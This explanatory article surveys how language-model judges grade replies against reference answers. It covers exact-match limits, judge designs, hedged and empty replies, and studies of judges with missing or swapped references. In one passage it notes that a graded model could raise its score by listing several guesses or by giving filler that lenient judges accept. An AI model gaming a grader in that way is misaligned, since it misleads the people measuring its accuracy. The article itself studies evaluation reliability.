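# Grading against a reference answer: how judge models treat missing, hedged and vague replies

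## How a judge model grades an answer against a reference

Researchers measure a language model's factual accuracy by asking it questions with known answers and counting how often it gets them right. The known answer is called the reference answer, and the model's reply is the candidate answer. Comparing the two is trivial when the questions are multiple choice. It is harder when the model replies in its own words, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and a reply can be half right, hedged or empty. Many tests therefore use a second language model, called the judge, to compare the answers.

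A judge is a function. It takes a question *q*, a reference answer *r* and a candidate answer *a*, and returns a grade *g*:

*g* = *J*(*q*, *r*, *a*)

In the simplest case, the judge grades an answer as either correct or incorrect. Some benchmarks add a third grade, "not attempted", for replies that don't commit to an answer. A judge can reject a correct answer, which is a strict error, or accept a wrong one, which is a lenient error.

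*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 short factual questions, includes the question "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" The reference answer is "University of Massachusetts Amherst". A program that only checks whether the text matches would reject "UMass Amherst", which most people would accept.

### From text matching to judge models

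Exact match is the traditional way to score short answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that it cannot handle synonyms, reordered words, different formats or partly correct answers. For example, if the reference is "June 24, 1896", the reply "24 June 1896" scores zero.

Exact match can reject many correct answers, and it affects some models much more than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 400 trivia questions and compared automatic grades with human ones. Human graders accepted 91.5% of the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, while exact match accepted 58.25%. For a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the figures were 56.5% and 0.25%, presumably because that model put nearly every answer inside a sentence. A looser program, which accepts any reply that contains the reference, accepted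 70% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 46.25% of Llama 2's. GPT-4 Turbo acting as judge came much closer to the human graders, accepting 90% and 59%. The looser program still ranked the nine models in almost the same order as the human graders did, so it could show which model was better even though its scores were wrong.

Researchers moved from text matching to judge models in only a few years. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans published 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions and had people grade each reply for truth and for informativeness. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. Because human grading was expensive, they also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 (trained it further on chosen examples) to predict the human truth grades, which it did with 90–96% accuracy. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question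 Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) then reported that a general-purpose model given only a prompt was a reasonable substitute for human graders, though it missed unsupported statements in long answers. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) used an ordinary GPT-4 as the judge for TruthfulQA, with lists of typical right and wrong answers in its prompt. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues found that TruthfulQA's questions had entered training data and that some of its reference answers were wrong.

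### Three designs

Judges differ in what they may use to reach a grade, apart from the question and the candidate answer.

A reference-only judge is instructed to decide from the reference and ignore its parametric knowledge, which is what it knows from training. Thakur and colleagues tried a strict version of this prompt, which tells the judge to reject a reply unless it contains all the information in the reference and the judge can see that the two agree without using world knowledge. Under that rule, "the flagship campus of the Massachusetts state university system" fails as an answer to the Hibbett question, although it describes the right place.

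A reference-only judge can find only that a reply matches the reference, contradicts it, or does neither. It cannot tell whether an answer missing from the reference is true or false. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about where Walt Disney's body is. Lin and colleagues stored several true answers, including that the body was cremated and that it was interred in Forest Lawn Memorial Park. If they had stored only the cemetery, the reply "he was cremated" would look no better than "he was frozen", a well-known myth. Likewise, if a reply names the right university and adds a graduation year that is not in the reference, the judge cannot check the year.

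A judge model may also fail to follow an instruction to ignore its own knowledge. Thakur and colleagues saw small judges sometimes grade from their own knowledge even when the prompt included the references.

A reference-free judge, *J*(*q*, *a*), sees only the question and the answer, so it must rely on its parametric knowledge. It can credit a correct answer that is missing from the stored references, and it can catch a false detail in an otherwise correct reply. It can't do either reliably when it lacks the relevant facts, and test designers often choose obscure facts deliberately. When Haas and colleagues ran their benchmark in 2025, the best model answered about 55% of the questions correctly from memory. As a reference-free judge, that model would have had no sound basis for grading answers to many of the rest.

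The fine-tuned judge from 2021 closely resembles this design. Each of its training examples consisted of a question, an answer and a true-or-false label, with no separate field for a reference. But about 6,900 of those examples used TruthfulQA's own true and false reference answers, so the judge was trained on much of the answer key.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested four small judge models, of seven to nine billion parameters, with and without a reference answer. The judges rated one right and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from three benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the reference raised the share of right answers rated 4 or 5 from 73.3% to 97.5%, and widened the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

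This comparison somewhat overstates how much a reference helps. The right answers were the benchmarks' own reference texts, so a judge that could see the reference only had to recognize a copy. Real candidate answers contain rewording, hedges and added material. Even then, the judges rated 2.5% of the copies below 4. Larger judges with more knowledge would probably also benefit less from having a reference.

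A mixed judge starts from the reference and uses its parametric knowledge, or evidence from a search, when the reference is not enough to grade the reply. TruthfulQA's human graders worked this way. About 80% of the replies they graded closely matched a stored answer in meaning. Another 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, for which no source would have helped. The graders looked for sources only for the small remainder. That low figure depends on TruthfulQA storing several true and false answers for each question. Graders would probably need to search more often on a benchmark with one reference per question.

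The mixed design can give credit for correct answers that the reference omits. But unlike in the other two designs, the reference and the judge's knowledge may conflict, so someone has to decide in advance which prevails.

### Seven replies to one question

Every test design also needs a rule for how the judge grades replies that are neither plainly right nor wrong. The table gives seven constructed replies to the Hibbett question.

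| Kind of reply | Constructed example | Relation to the reference | What a rule has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "University of Massachusetts Amherst." | Matches | Nothing |
| Hedged but right | "I think it was the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but I'm not certain." | Matches, with doubt | Whether doubt cancels an answer |
| Vague | "A university in Massachusetts." | Compatible, but less specific | How much detail the question requires |
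| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know." | Neither matches nor contradicts | Which grade it gets |
| Undecided list | "Either the University of Massachusetts Amherst or Boston University." | Contains the reference and a rival | Whether naming the right answer is enough |
| Filler | "His undergraduate years prepared him well for his later career." | Neither matches nor contradicts | Whether it counts as an attempt |
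| Wrong | "Boston University." | Contradicts | Nothing |

An admission of ignorance, a list of possible answers that doesn't choose one, filler, and a refusal to reply are all non-answers, because they commit to no answer. A vague answer commits to something true, but it is less specific than the question requires.

Judge models could already grade exact and wrong replies easily in 2024. When Thakur and colleagues sorted one weak model's errors by type, GPT-4 Turbo correctly rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing. It rejected only 33.9% of the answers that left out part of what the question required, and Llama 3 70B, another of the better judges, rejected 23.3%. Part of that gap may come from the judges' instructions. The human graders had written guidelines that counted "December" as incorrect if the reference was "December 20", but in the prompt that Thakur and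 colleagues print for their main runs, they ask the judge only whether the response is correct given the references.

Graders need a rule for hedged replies because a reply can give the right name and express doubt about it in the same sentence. TruthfulQA's graders gave a hedged truth 0.8 and a hedged falsehood 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as true. A hedge could therefore lower an answer's score but not change whether it counted as true.

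A judge can easily recognize "I don't know", but deciding how to grade it is more difficult. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. To expose such a model, they also score informativeness, and "I have no comment" gets 0.1 when the question has an answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) takes the same approach in its instructions for human raters, which also class entirely off-topic text as uninformative.

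Guerra and colleagues' rubrics show how adding a reference answer can unintentionally change the way a judge treats a non-answer. Without a reference, their judges rate truthfulness and are instructed to score appropriate uncertainty highly. When given a reference, the same judges instead rate the answer's consistency with it, on a scale from contradiction to full agreement. "I don't know" neither contradicts the Hibbett reference nor agrees with it, so it has no obvious place on that scale.

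The looser text-matching program wrongly accepts an answer that lists several candidates without choosing one, because the list contains the reference. If a judge does the same, the model being graded can raise its score by listing guesses.

Filler is a more basic problem because it gives the judge nothing to compare with the reference. Thakur and colleagues tested an extreme case by answering every question with only "Yes" or "Sure". Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, marked a significant number of these replies correct. The researchers suspect that the judge may end up grading one of the references in its prompt instead, but they did not establish the cause. Those judges are now old, but Haas and colleagues found in 2025 that a single judge could still grade soft refusals differently on repeated runs.

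The choice of grading rules can affect a score more than real differences between models do. Suppose a model answered seven questions, giving each of these seven kinds of reply once. A judge that accepts only complete, unhedged answers would mark one correct. A judge that also accepts hedged answers, vague answers and lists would mark four correct. TruthfulQA's truth score alone would be six out of seven, because only the last reply makes a false claim.

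### A default grading template

Many researchers rely on their testing software's defaults for these rules. A current example is Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to *Model Grading*, UK AISI's documentation on judges in Inspect, the default prompt contains the task, the submission and a criterion. The criterion comes straight from the dataset, so for the Hibbett question it would be just "University of Massachusetts Amherst". The judge reasons in writing and ends with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. Each field is enclosed in markers with a random code, new for every request, so that the judge cannot mistake part of the submission for the criterion.

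The wording of the central question matters. *R/scorer-model.R*, a 2025 adaptation of an earlier version of Inspect's templates for the programming language R, has two variants. The general one is "Does the submission meet the criterion?" The other is "Does the submission contain the content in the expert answer?" and belongs to a narrower scorer, which UK AISI recommends for checking whether an output contains a particular fact. If the second question is taken literally, the undecided list passes because it includes the right university. Neither variant includes an instruction to use or ignore parametric knowledge, so whether the judge is reference-only or mixed depends on how the chosen model behaves.

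By default, Inspect has no grade for non-answers. Users can turn on partial credit, normally worth half a point, but that option is for answers that are close to correct. If the judge produces no readable verdict, Inspect leaves the reply unscored. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, by contrast, text-matching scorers mark a reply incorrect when the required answer pattern is absent. Both rules deal with format failures. "I don't know" is readable, so the judge must still call it correct or incorrect.

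An example in UK AISI's guide applies this default scorer to SimpleQA Verified, which Haas and colleagues score with three grades. If the judge marks every non-answer incorrect, the share of questions answered correctly stays the same, but the results no longer separate wrong answers from cases where the model declined to answer.

If the user names no judge, the model under test grades its own answers. By default, the judge also runs with its provider's standard settings, which often include some randomness, so the grade of a borderline reply can change from one run to the next.

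## What judges do without a reference: the No Free Labels study

A judge without a reference answer can grade well only if it knows the answer itself. To measure how much this matters, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues at Kensho Technologies compared judges' grades with experts' grades in *No Free Labels* (2025), separating the questions each judge could answer from those it could not.

### Questions, replies and judges

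Nine financial analysts wrote 160 questions on business and finance, in pairs, with a reference answer to each. In one pair, the first question is how an accounting standard treats short-term or low-value leases, and the follow-up is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each question took about an hour to create, and the team checked every answer at least twice.

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models. The reference answers to these questions came from GPT-4, and the researchers found 15 of the 40 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 had dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 instead of 3, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The researchers corrected all 15 answers by hand.

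Six models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 2 2B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 replies. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Three people graded each reply and marked it incorrect if it contained any error. The analysts did most of the grading, and the researchers helped with the MT-Bench items. Dropping the 13% of cases without a clear verdict left 1,036 graded replies.

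Five of the six models also served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, did not reliably follow the output format. Each judge graded every reply five times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge saw no reference, a reference it had written itself, or the human reference. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the experts' grades showed which questions each judge could answer correctly.

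### Agreement on known and unknown questions

Krumdick and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = 1 − (1 − *p*ₒ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which judge and experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each graded at random in their usual proportions. If both accept 70% of replies, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so actual agreement of 79% gives a κ of 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

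The table gives κ for the task in which the judge grades one reply at a time, as Krumdick and colleagues report it.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
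| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.18 on questions it could not answer. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did reasonably well on questions it could answer but was close to chance on the others. With the human reference, every judge scored at least 0.56 on the questions it could not answer. The reference also helped on questions the judge could answer, but less.

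Question difficulty can't explain most of the gap. The questions a judge gets wrong are harder on average, and replies to them might be harder for anyone to grade, but the same judges graded the same replies much better once they had the human reference. The margins of error are wide, about ±0.14 for GPT-4o on the questions it could not answer, but the jump from 0.16 to 0.81 is far larger.

In GPT-4o's row, κ with a reference is also higher on questions the model could not answer than on those it could. This probably reflects how κ is calculated rather than better grading, since κ tends to be lower when most replies in a group deserve the same grade. GPT-4o's F1, which combines the share of accepted replies that were right with the share of right replies accepted, was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.84 on the rest.

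In a second task, the judge saw one right and one wrong reply and had to pick the more correct one. Without a reference, GPT-4o had a κ of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it could not. With the human reference, these rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Phi-4 without a reference had a κ of −0.08 on questions it could not answer, slightly worse than guessing.

The experts graded using the human reference and were told to treat it as correct even if they found an error in it. Showing a judge the same reference would therefore raise its agreement with the experts somewhat, even if the reference were wrong. The references in this study were carefully checked, so agreement with the experts is probably a close measure of correct grading. The same agreement on a benchmark with unchecked references would be weaker evidence of that.

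### Why an overall average hides the gap

Without a reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.46 on the questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others. Its overall κ of 0.47 obscures the lower score, partly because GPT-4o had answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly, so replies to those questions make up most of the total.

The other part comes from how the overall κ is calculated. Yi 1.5 34B had an overall κ of 0.38, but scored 0.23 on the questions it could answer and 0.18 on those it could not. The overall κ can be higher than the κ of either group because it also rises when a judge accepts more replies to easy questions than to hard ones.

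A constructed example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 replies to easy questions, 80 of them right, and 100 replies to hard questions, 20 of them right. A judge accepts 80 replies at random from the easy group and 20 at random from the hard group. Its κ is 0 within each group because its choices don't depend on whether a reply is right. But over all 200 replies it agrees with the experts 68% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so its overall κ is 0.36.

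A judge with a respectable average may therefore be reliable only on easy questions. The problem is worse on harder benchmarks, where the judge knows fewer of the answers. It is also worse when the candidate is stronger than the judge, because the candidate is then often right where the judge is wrong.

### References written by a model, and wrong references

A judge can easily write its own reference, but this helped mainly on questions it could already answer. When GPT-4o chose between two replies, its own reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on those questions. On the others, κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A judge that uses its own wrong answer as the reference will reject correct replies and accept those that share its mistake.

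Krumdick and colleagues also found that, on average, judges accepted more wrong replies when the replies were their own, whichever kind of reference they had. The difference was especially large with no reference or with the judge's own reference, and the human reference reduced it.

The correctness of a reference mattered much more than who wrote it. When the researchers used only GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared. Test designers can therefore save work by having a model draft the references and experts check them. The drafting model should preferably not be the judge, because using its own references affects how it grades its own replies.

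The team also gave judges deliberately wrong references, which led them to reject many correct replies. Unrelated references did not have this effect, presumably because a judge can easily see that they don't apply. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none at all. The judges still accepted some replies that contradicted a wrong reference. Most of these were reasoning errors, but GPT-4o sometimes overruled a reference it recognized as wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) directly tests this conflict between judge and reference.

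### A weak judge with a good reference

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered fewer than half of the finance questions correctly, had an overall κ of 0.63 when it graded single replies with the human reference. GPT-4o had a κ of 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own reference. Qwen's κ was again clearly higher when the researchers rewrote the prompts.

Its advantage was smaller when the judges chose between two replies. Qwen had an F1 of 0.85 with the human reference, while GPT-4o had 0.82 without a reference and 0.86 with its own reference, so the weak judge did about as well as the strong one.

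Given the same human reference, GPT-4o scored 0.68 on single replies, only 0.05 more than Qwen. The reference raised GPT-4o's score by 0.21. For questions like these, someone with a fixed budget would probably do better to spend it on checking the references than on a more expensive judge.

Badshah and Sajjad had seen a similar pattern in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a smaller study of short-answer questions. Models that had answered a question wrongly still graded replies to it accurately when they could compare them with the reference, which is easier than producing an answer.

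### Too generous or too strict

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) extended the comparison to three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to mark wrong answers as correct. Adding a reference flipped up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings.

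The 85% is a maximum, so it does not describe a typical test. A changed verdict is also not necessarily a better one, since a judge that simply follows the reference would change its verdict to match a wrong reference too. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala therefore compared a subset of the verdicts with human grades, and found that the changes generally brought the judges into agreement with the human graders. They advise anyone who plans to use a reference-free judge to test it first on a sample with references.

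Leniency of this kind can shrink the differences between models. If a model's true accuracy is *t*, and the judge makes strict errors on a share *s* of right answers and lenient errors on a share *l* of wrong ones, the measured accuracy *m* is:

*m* = *t*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *t*)*l*

Suppose *s* is 10% and *l* is 40%. A model that is right 80% of the time gets a measured score of 80%, but a model that is right 40% of the time gets 60%. The measured difference is 20 points instead of the true 40, so a researcher comparing the two would greatly overestimate the weaker model.

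Judges may be generous because wrong answers often read well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested this by having 12 judge models rate open-ended replies one at a time. It found that the ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most replies seem strong in isolation.

But reference-free judges can also be too strict. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash short answers to check, with instructions that named the kinds of defect to look for. It flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when given only the question and the answer, and 20% when given only the answer.

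The researchers suggest that the question prompted the judge to come up with its own answer and use it as a reference. If so, this is the same failure as in Krumdick and colleagues' tests with self-written references. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones may lean toward accepting or rejecting answers, and its instructions probably influence which.

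### When many answers are acceptable

The same October 2026 paper identifies a limit to the case for references. All three authors work for Hosho, a company in the field. They tested what information a judge needs by changing only the material in its prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong items the judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone, so guessing would score 0.5.

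On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to questions with a single correct answer, the judge scored 0.645 with neither a reference nor any source text. It scored 0.852 when given the background knowledge needed to answer, and 0.919 when given the reference instead. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores.

Some of that advantage arose because the correct answers repeated the reference, as in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. On a fairer measure, the share of wrong answers caught, the judge still did slightly better with the reference (88.2%) than with the background knowledge (85.0%).

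News summaries gave the opposite result. Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to find sentences that misreported an article, and used a correct, human-written summary of the article as the reference.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
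| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference alone did not help, and the small drop from 0.565 to 0.552 is within noise. Giving it the reference alongside the article clearly did harm, more than doubling the share of correct sentences it flagged. The judge seems to have relied mainly on the reference even when it had the article, perhaps because two short summaries are easier to compare than a summary and a long text.

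The number of acceptable answers explains the difference. If a question has exactly one correct answer, any reply with a different meaning is wrong, so the judge can grade every reply using only the reference. But when many answers are acceptable, a reply can differ from the reference and still be right, and the reference is then little help in grading it.

Suppose an article reports ten facts and a good summary includes any three of them, which allows 120 possible selections. Two such summaries chosen at random will share 0.9 facts on average. If one is the reference, a judge would find that it doesn't support about two of the three facts in the other, even though the article supports all three.

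The evidence for this limit is fairly narrow. It comes from one judge model, one set of questions and one set of summaries, although the researchers ran each test three times. They had predicted the results for news summaries, but in records that outsiders cannot check. The test on single-answer questions was exploratory.

In another test, Kumar and colleagues found that a more capable judge did not make up for missing source text. They had three judges check 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. The most capable judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and the three judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. All three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The claims depended on what a particular document said, which general knowledge cannot supply. A more capable judge could still do better on questions about well-known facts.

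Krumdick and colleagues chose questions with unambiguous answers and left out MT-Bench's open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, so their results apply to questions with one correct answer. Most short factual questions are like this. David Hibbett received his bachelor's degree from one university, so a reply that names another is wrong. A question that asks for one film by a director who made twenty is closer to the news summaries, and a single stored title would be an incomplete reference. The test designer could store all twenty titles or rewrite the question so that only one film fits.

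## What judges do when the reference contradicts them: the swapped-reference experiment

In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o sometimes overruled a reference it recognized as wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, a team from Seoul National University and LG AI Research measured how often that happens. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and counted a grade as right only if it agreed with the reference in the prompt. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o got 98.5% of its grades right with the original references and 49.8% with the false ones.

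### Four pairings of reference and reply

Each test item has a question, two references and two candidate answers. One candidate is a sentence that gives the original answer, and the other is a sentence that gives the false one. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, and people checked them. For the Hibbett question, with Boston University as the false answer, the four pairings would be:

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer | Right grade |
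|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts Amherst (original) | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Correct |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst (original) | Boston University | Incorrect |
| Boston University (swapped) | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Incorrect |
| Boston University (swapped) | Boston University | Correct |

A judge model that has learned where Hibbett studied could grade the top two rows correctly without using the reference, so only the bottom two rows show whether it follows the reference.

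The researchers calculate accuracy separately for the original and the swapped references. Each figure is the average of the share of matching answers the judge accepts and the share of non-matching answers it rejects. The accuracy gap is the difference:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0 points. A judge that ignores the reference and always grades by the true answer would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A judge that rejects every reply would score 50% with either set of references.

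For the main runs, the team used the grading prompt from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions. The prompt defines a correct answer by comparison with the reference, but it doesn't instruct the judge to ignore its own knowledge.

### Four ways to choose a false reference

The team took 1,000 questions from each of the datasets NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), SciQ (school science) and PopQA (people and things of varying fame), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds).

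One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the correct answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces that answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, here Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might believe, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The team kept only the plausible replacements that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

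A popularity swap replaces the reference with one of the 50 most or 50 least famous people in PopQA, ranked by Wikipedia page views. Buffon becomes Elizabeth II in the famous version and Izumi Iimura in the obscure one. Finally, an evaluator-knowledge swap replaces the reference with the judge's own answer, where that differs from the original, so that the judge agrees with the changed reference.

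### What the judges got wrong

The thirteen judges came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The table gives results for nine of them on SciQ with random swaps. "Thinking" marks versions of Qwen that reason at length before answering.

| Judge | Accuracy gap (points) | Matching answers accepted, swapped reference | True answers rejected, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|
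| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 44.3 | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, thinking | 40.0 | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking | 13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |

When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched it and 85.5% of the true ones. This put its accuracy at 49.8%, close to chance, even though it was not guessing. It seems to have accepted an answer only if the answer both matched the reference and agreed with its own knowledge, which no answer can do when the reference is false.

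Qwen 2.5 72B came closer to grading from its own knowledge. It accepted about 77% of the true answers, even though they contradicted the reference, and rejected more than half of the answers that matched the reference. The thinking version of Qwen 3 4B accepted most answers of both kinds.

GPT-4o and the small thinking model have similar gaps but would distort a test in opposite directions, because GPT-4o's errors, measured against the reference, are mostly strict and the small thinking model's are mostly lenient. The researchers emphasize that judges reject answers that match the reference. That describes GPT-4o well, but not the thinking models or GPT-5, which mostly erred by accepting true answers that the reference contradicted.

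The gaps were smaller on most other datasets. With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was 37.3 points on NQ-Open and 27.1 on PopQA. The researchers suggest that PopQA is easier because it mostly asks "who" questions, so a random person's name still makes sense as an answer.

Plausible swaps produced much smaller gaps than random ones. On NQ-Open, Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 33.4 points with random swaps and 3.5 with plausible ones. GPT-4o's gap fell from 37.3 to 13.0. Most errors in real benchmarks are probably more like the plausible swaps, so the random-swap figures overstate how often a judge would depart from an ordinary wrong reference.

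### Whether a more capable judge does better

The researchers conclude that the problem does not disappear with greater capacity, and call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support this only for increases in size among models that don't reason before answering. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the gaps for Qwen 2.5 were 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. The gap for Qwen 3 without thinking widened from 23.7 at 4 billion to 28.9 at 30 billion, while the gap for Llama 3.1 narrowed slightly, from 30.8 at 8 billion to 27.6 at 70 billion.

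Thinking cut the gap of Qwen 3 30B from 28.9 points to 7.2 on NQ-Open and from 49.3 to 13.8 on SciQ. It helped the 4B model less, cutting the gap from 23.7 to 14.6 on NQ-Open and from 44.3 to 40.0 on SciQ. With thinking, the 30B model followed the reference much better than the 4B model did.

The GPT models also improved with each release. On NQ-Open, the gap was 37.3 points for GPT-4o, 27.2 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers. That was GPT-5's largest gap on any dataset with random or plausible swaps. GPT-5 had written the plausible swaps itself, but it did nearly as well on the random ones, which it did not choose.

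The experiment therefore shows a serious fault in judges that were common in 2024 and early 2025, though the fault was nearly absent in the best judge tested. The result still matters for anyone who uses a small or older model as a judge to save money, and for published scores that depend on GPT-4o's grades.

### Evidence that the judge's own knowledge is the cause

The researchers attribute the errors to parametric knowledge. On their account, a judge that is confident of an answer discounts a reference that contradicts it.

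In the evaluator-knowledge swaps, the changed reference was the judge's own answer, and the gap on NQ-Open was close to zero. The judges could therefore apply a changed reference when they agreed with it, so they had not simply misunderstood the task or the output format.

This test includes only questions on which the judge's answer differs from the dataset's. For example, when asked for a word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", but the dataset's answer is "separationism". The original reference is therefore the one that conflicts with the judge's answer. If any conflict were enough to cause errors, the judges should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones, but they did about equally well. A judge probably overrules the reference mainly when it is confident in its own answer, and it is less likely to be confident on questions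 where that answer differs from the dataset's.

The popularity swaps fit that explanation. The gap was larger for every judge when the false reference named a famous person. One item gives Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, which a judge can easily identify as false. Another names Jeong Ji-u as the father of Ramkarpal Singh, which is harder to identify as false for a judge with little information about either man.

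FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. A model has usually seen a stable fact many times in training, but its knowledge of a recent one may be limited or out of date. The researchers offer the same explanation for the large gaps on SciQ, which covers settled science.

The team also read 50 examples in which GPT-4o had graded correctly at first but made an error when told to reason step by step. In all 50, the written reasoning relied on outside knowledge over the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The false reference was "Bing Russell", and the candidate answer gave the same name. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It then marked the answer incorrect. The researchers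 selected only cases that went wrong, so these examples show how such errors happen but not how common they are.

All thirteen judges had rejected every plausible replacement when asked directly, yet they mostly graded by these replacements when given them as references. Being able to identify a false reference is therefore not enough to make a judge depart from it. It also seems to matter how absurd the reference looks.

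### Whether instructions help

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to use only the reference. The judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, includes the line "Do not rely on external knowledge."

*Judging Against the Reference* tested a strongly worded prompt on GPT-4o. The prompt warns that the reference may differ from the judge's knowledge and forbids the judge to override the reference with "outside knowledge, web access, or personal beliefs". The paper also tested worked examples with swapped references, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy gap, in points.

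| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-4o followed the instruction only partly. Its gap on SciQ fell from 48.7 points to 34.1 with random swaps and barely changed with plausible ones. A benchmark that used GPT-4o with this instruction would not have graded answers entirely by the reference, even though its prompt required it.

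Step-by-step reasoning raised the random-swap gap on SciQ to 66.2 points. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes large conflicts worse and small ones better. But on PopQA it cut the random-swap gap from 27.1 points to 15.7, so the effect also depends on the questions. When the answer is settled science, reasoning may help the judge recall it and detect that the reference is wrong.

Reasoning hurt GPT-4o on SciQ but helped Qwen 3, perhaps because they reasoned differently. GPT-4o followed a prompt instruction to reason in at most five short points, while the thinking versions of Qwen are trained to reason at length. Longer reasoning may leave room to return to the instructions after noticing the conflict, but the experiment did not test this.

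The wording of the grading prompt mattered too. The researchers tried two older prompts on GPT-4o. The one from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* produced a random-swap gap of 74.3 points on SciQ.

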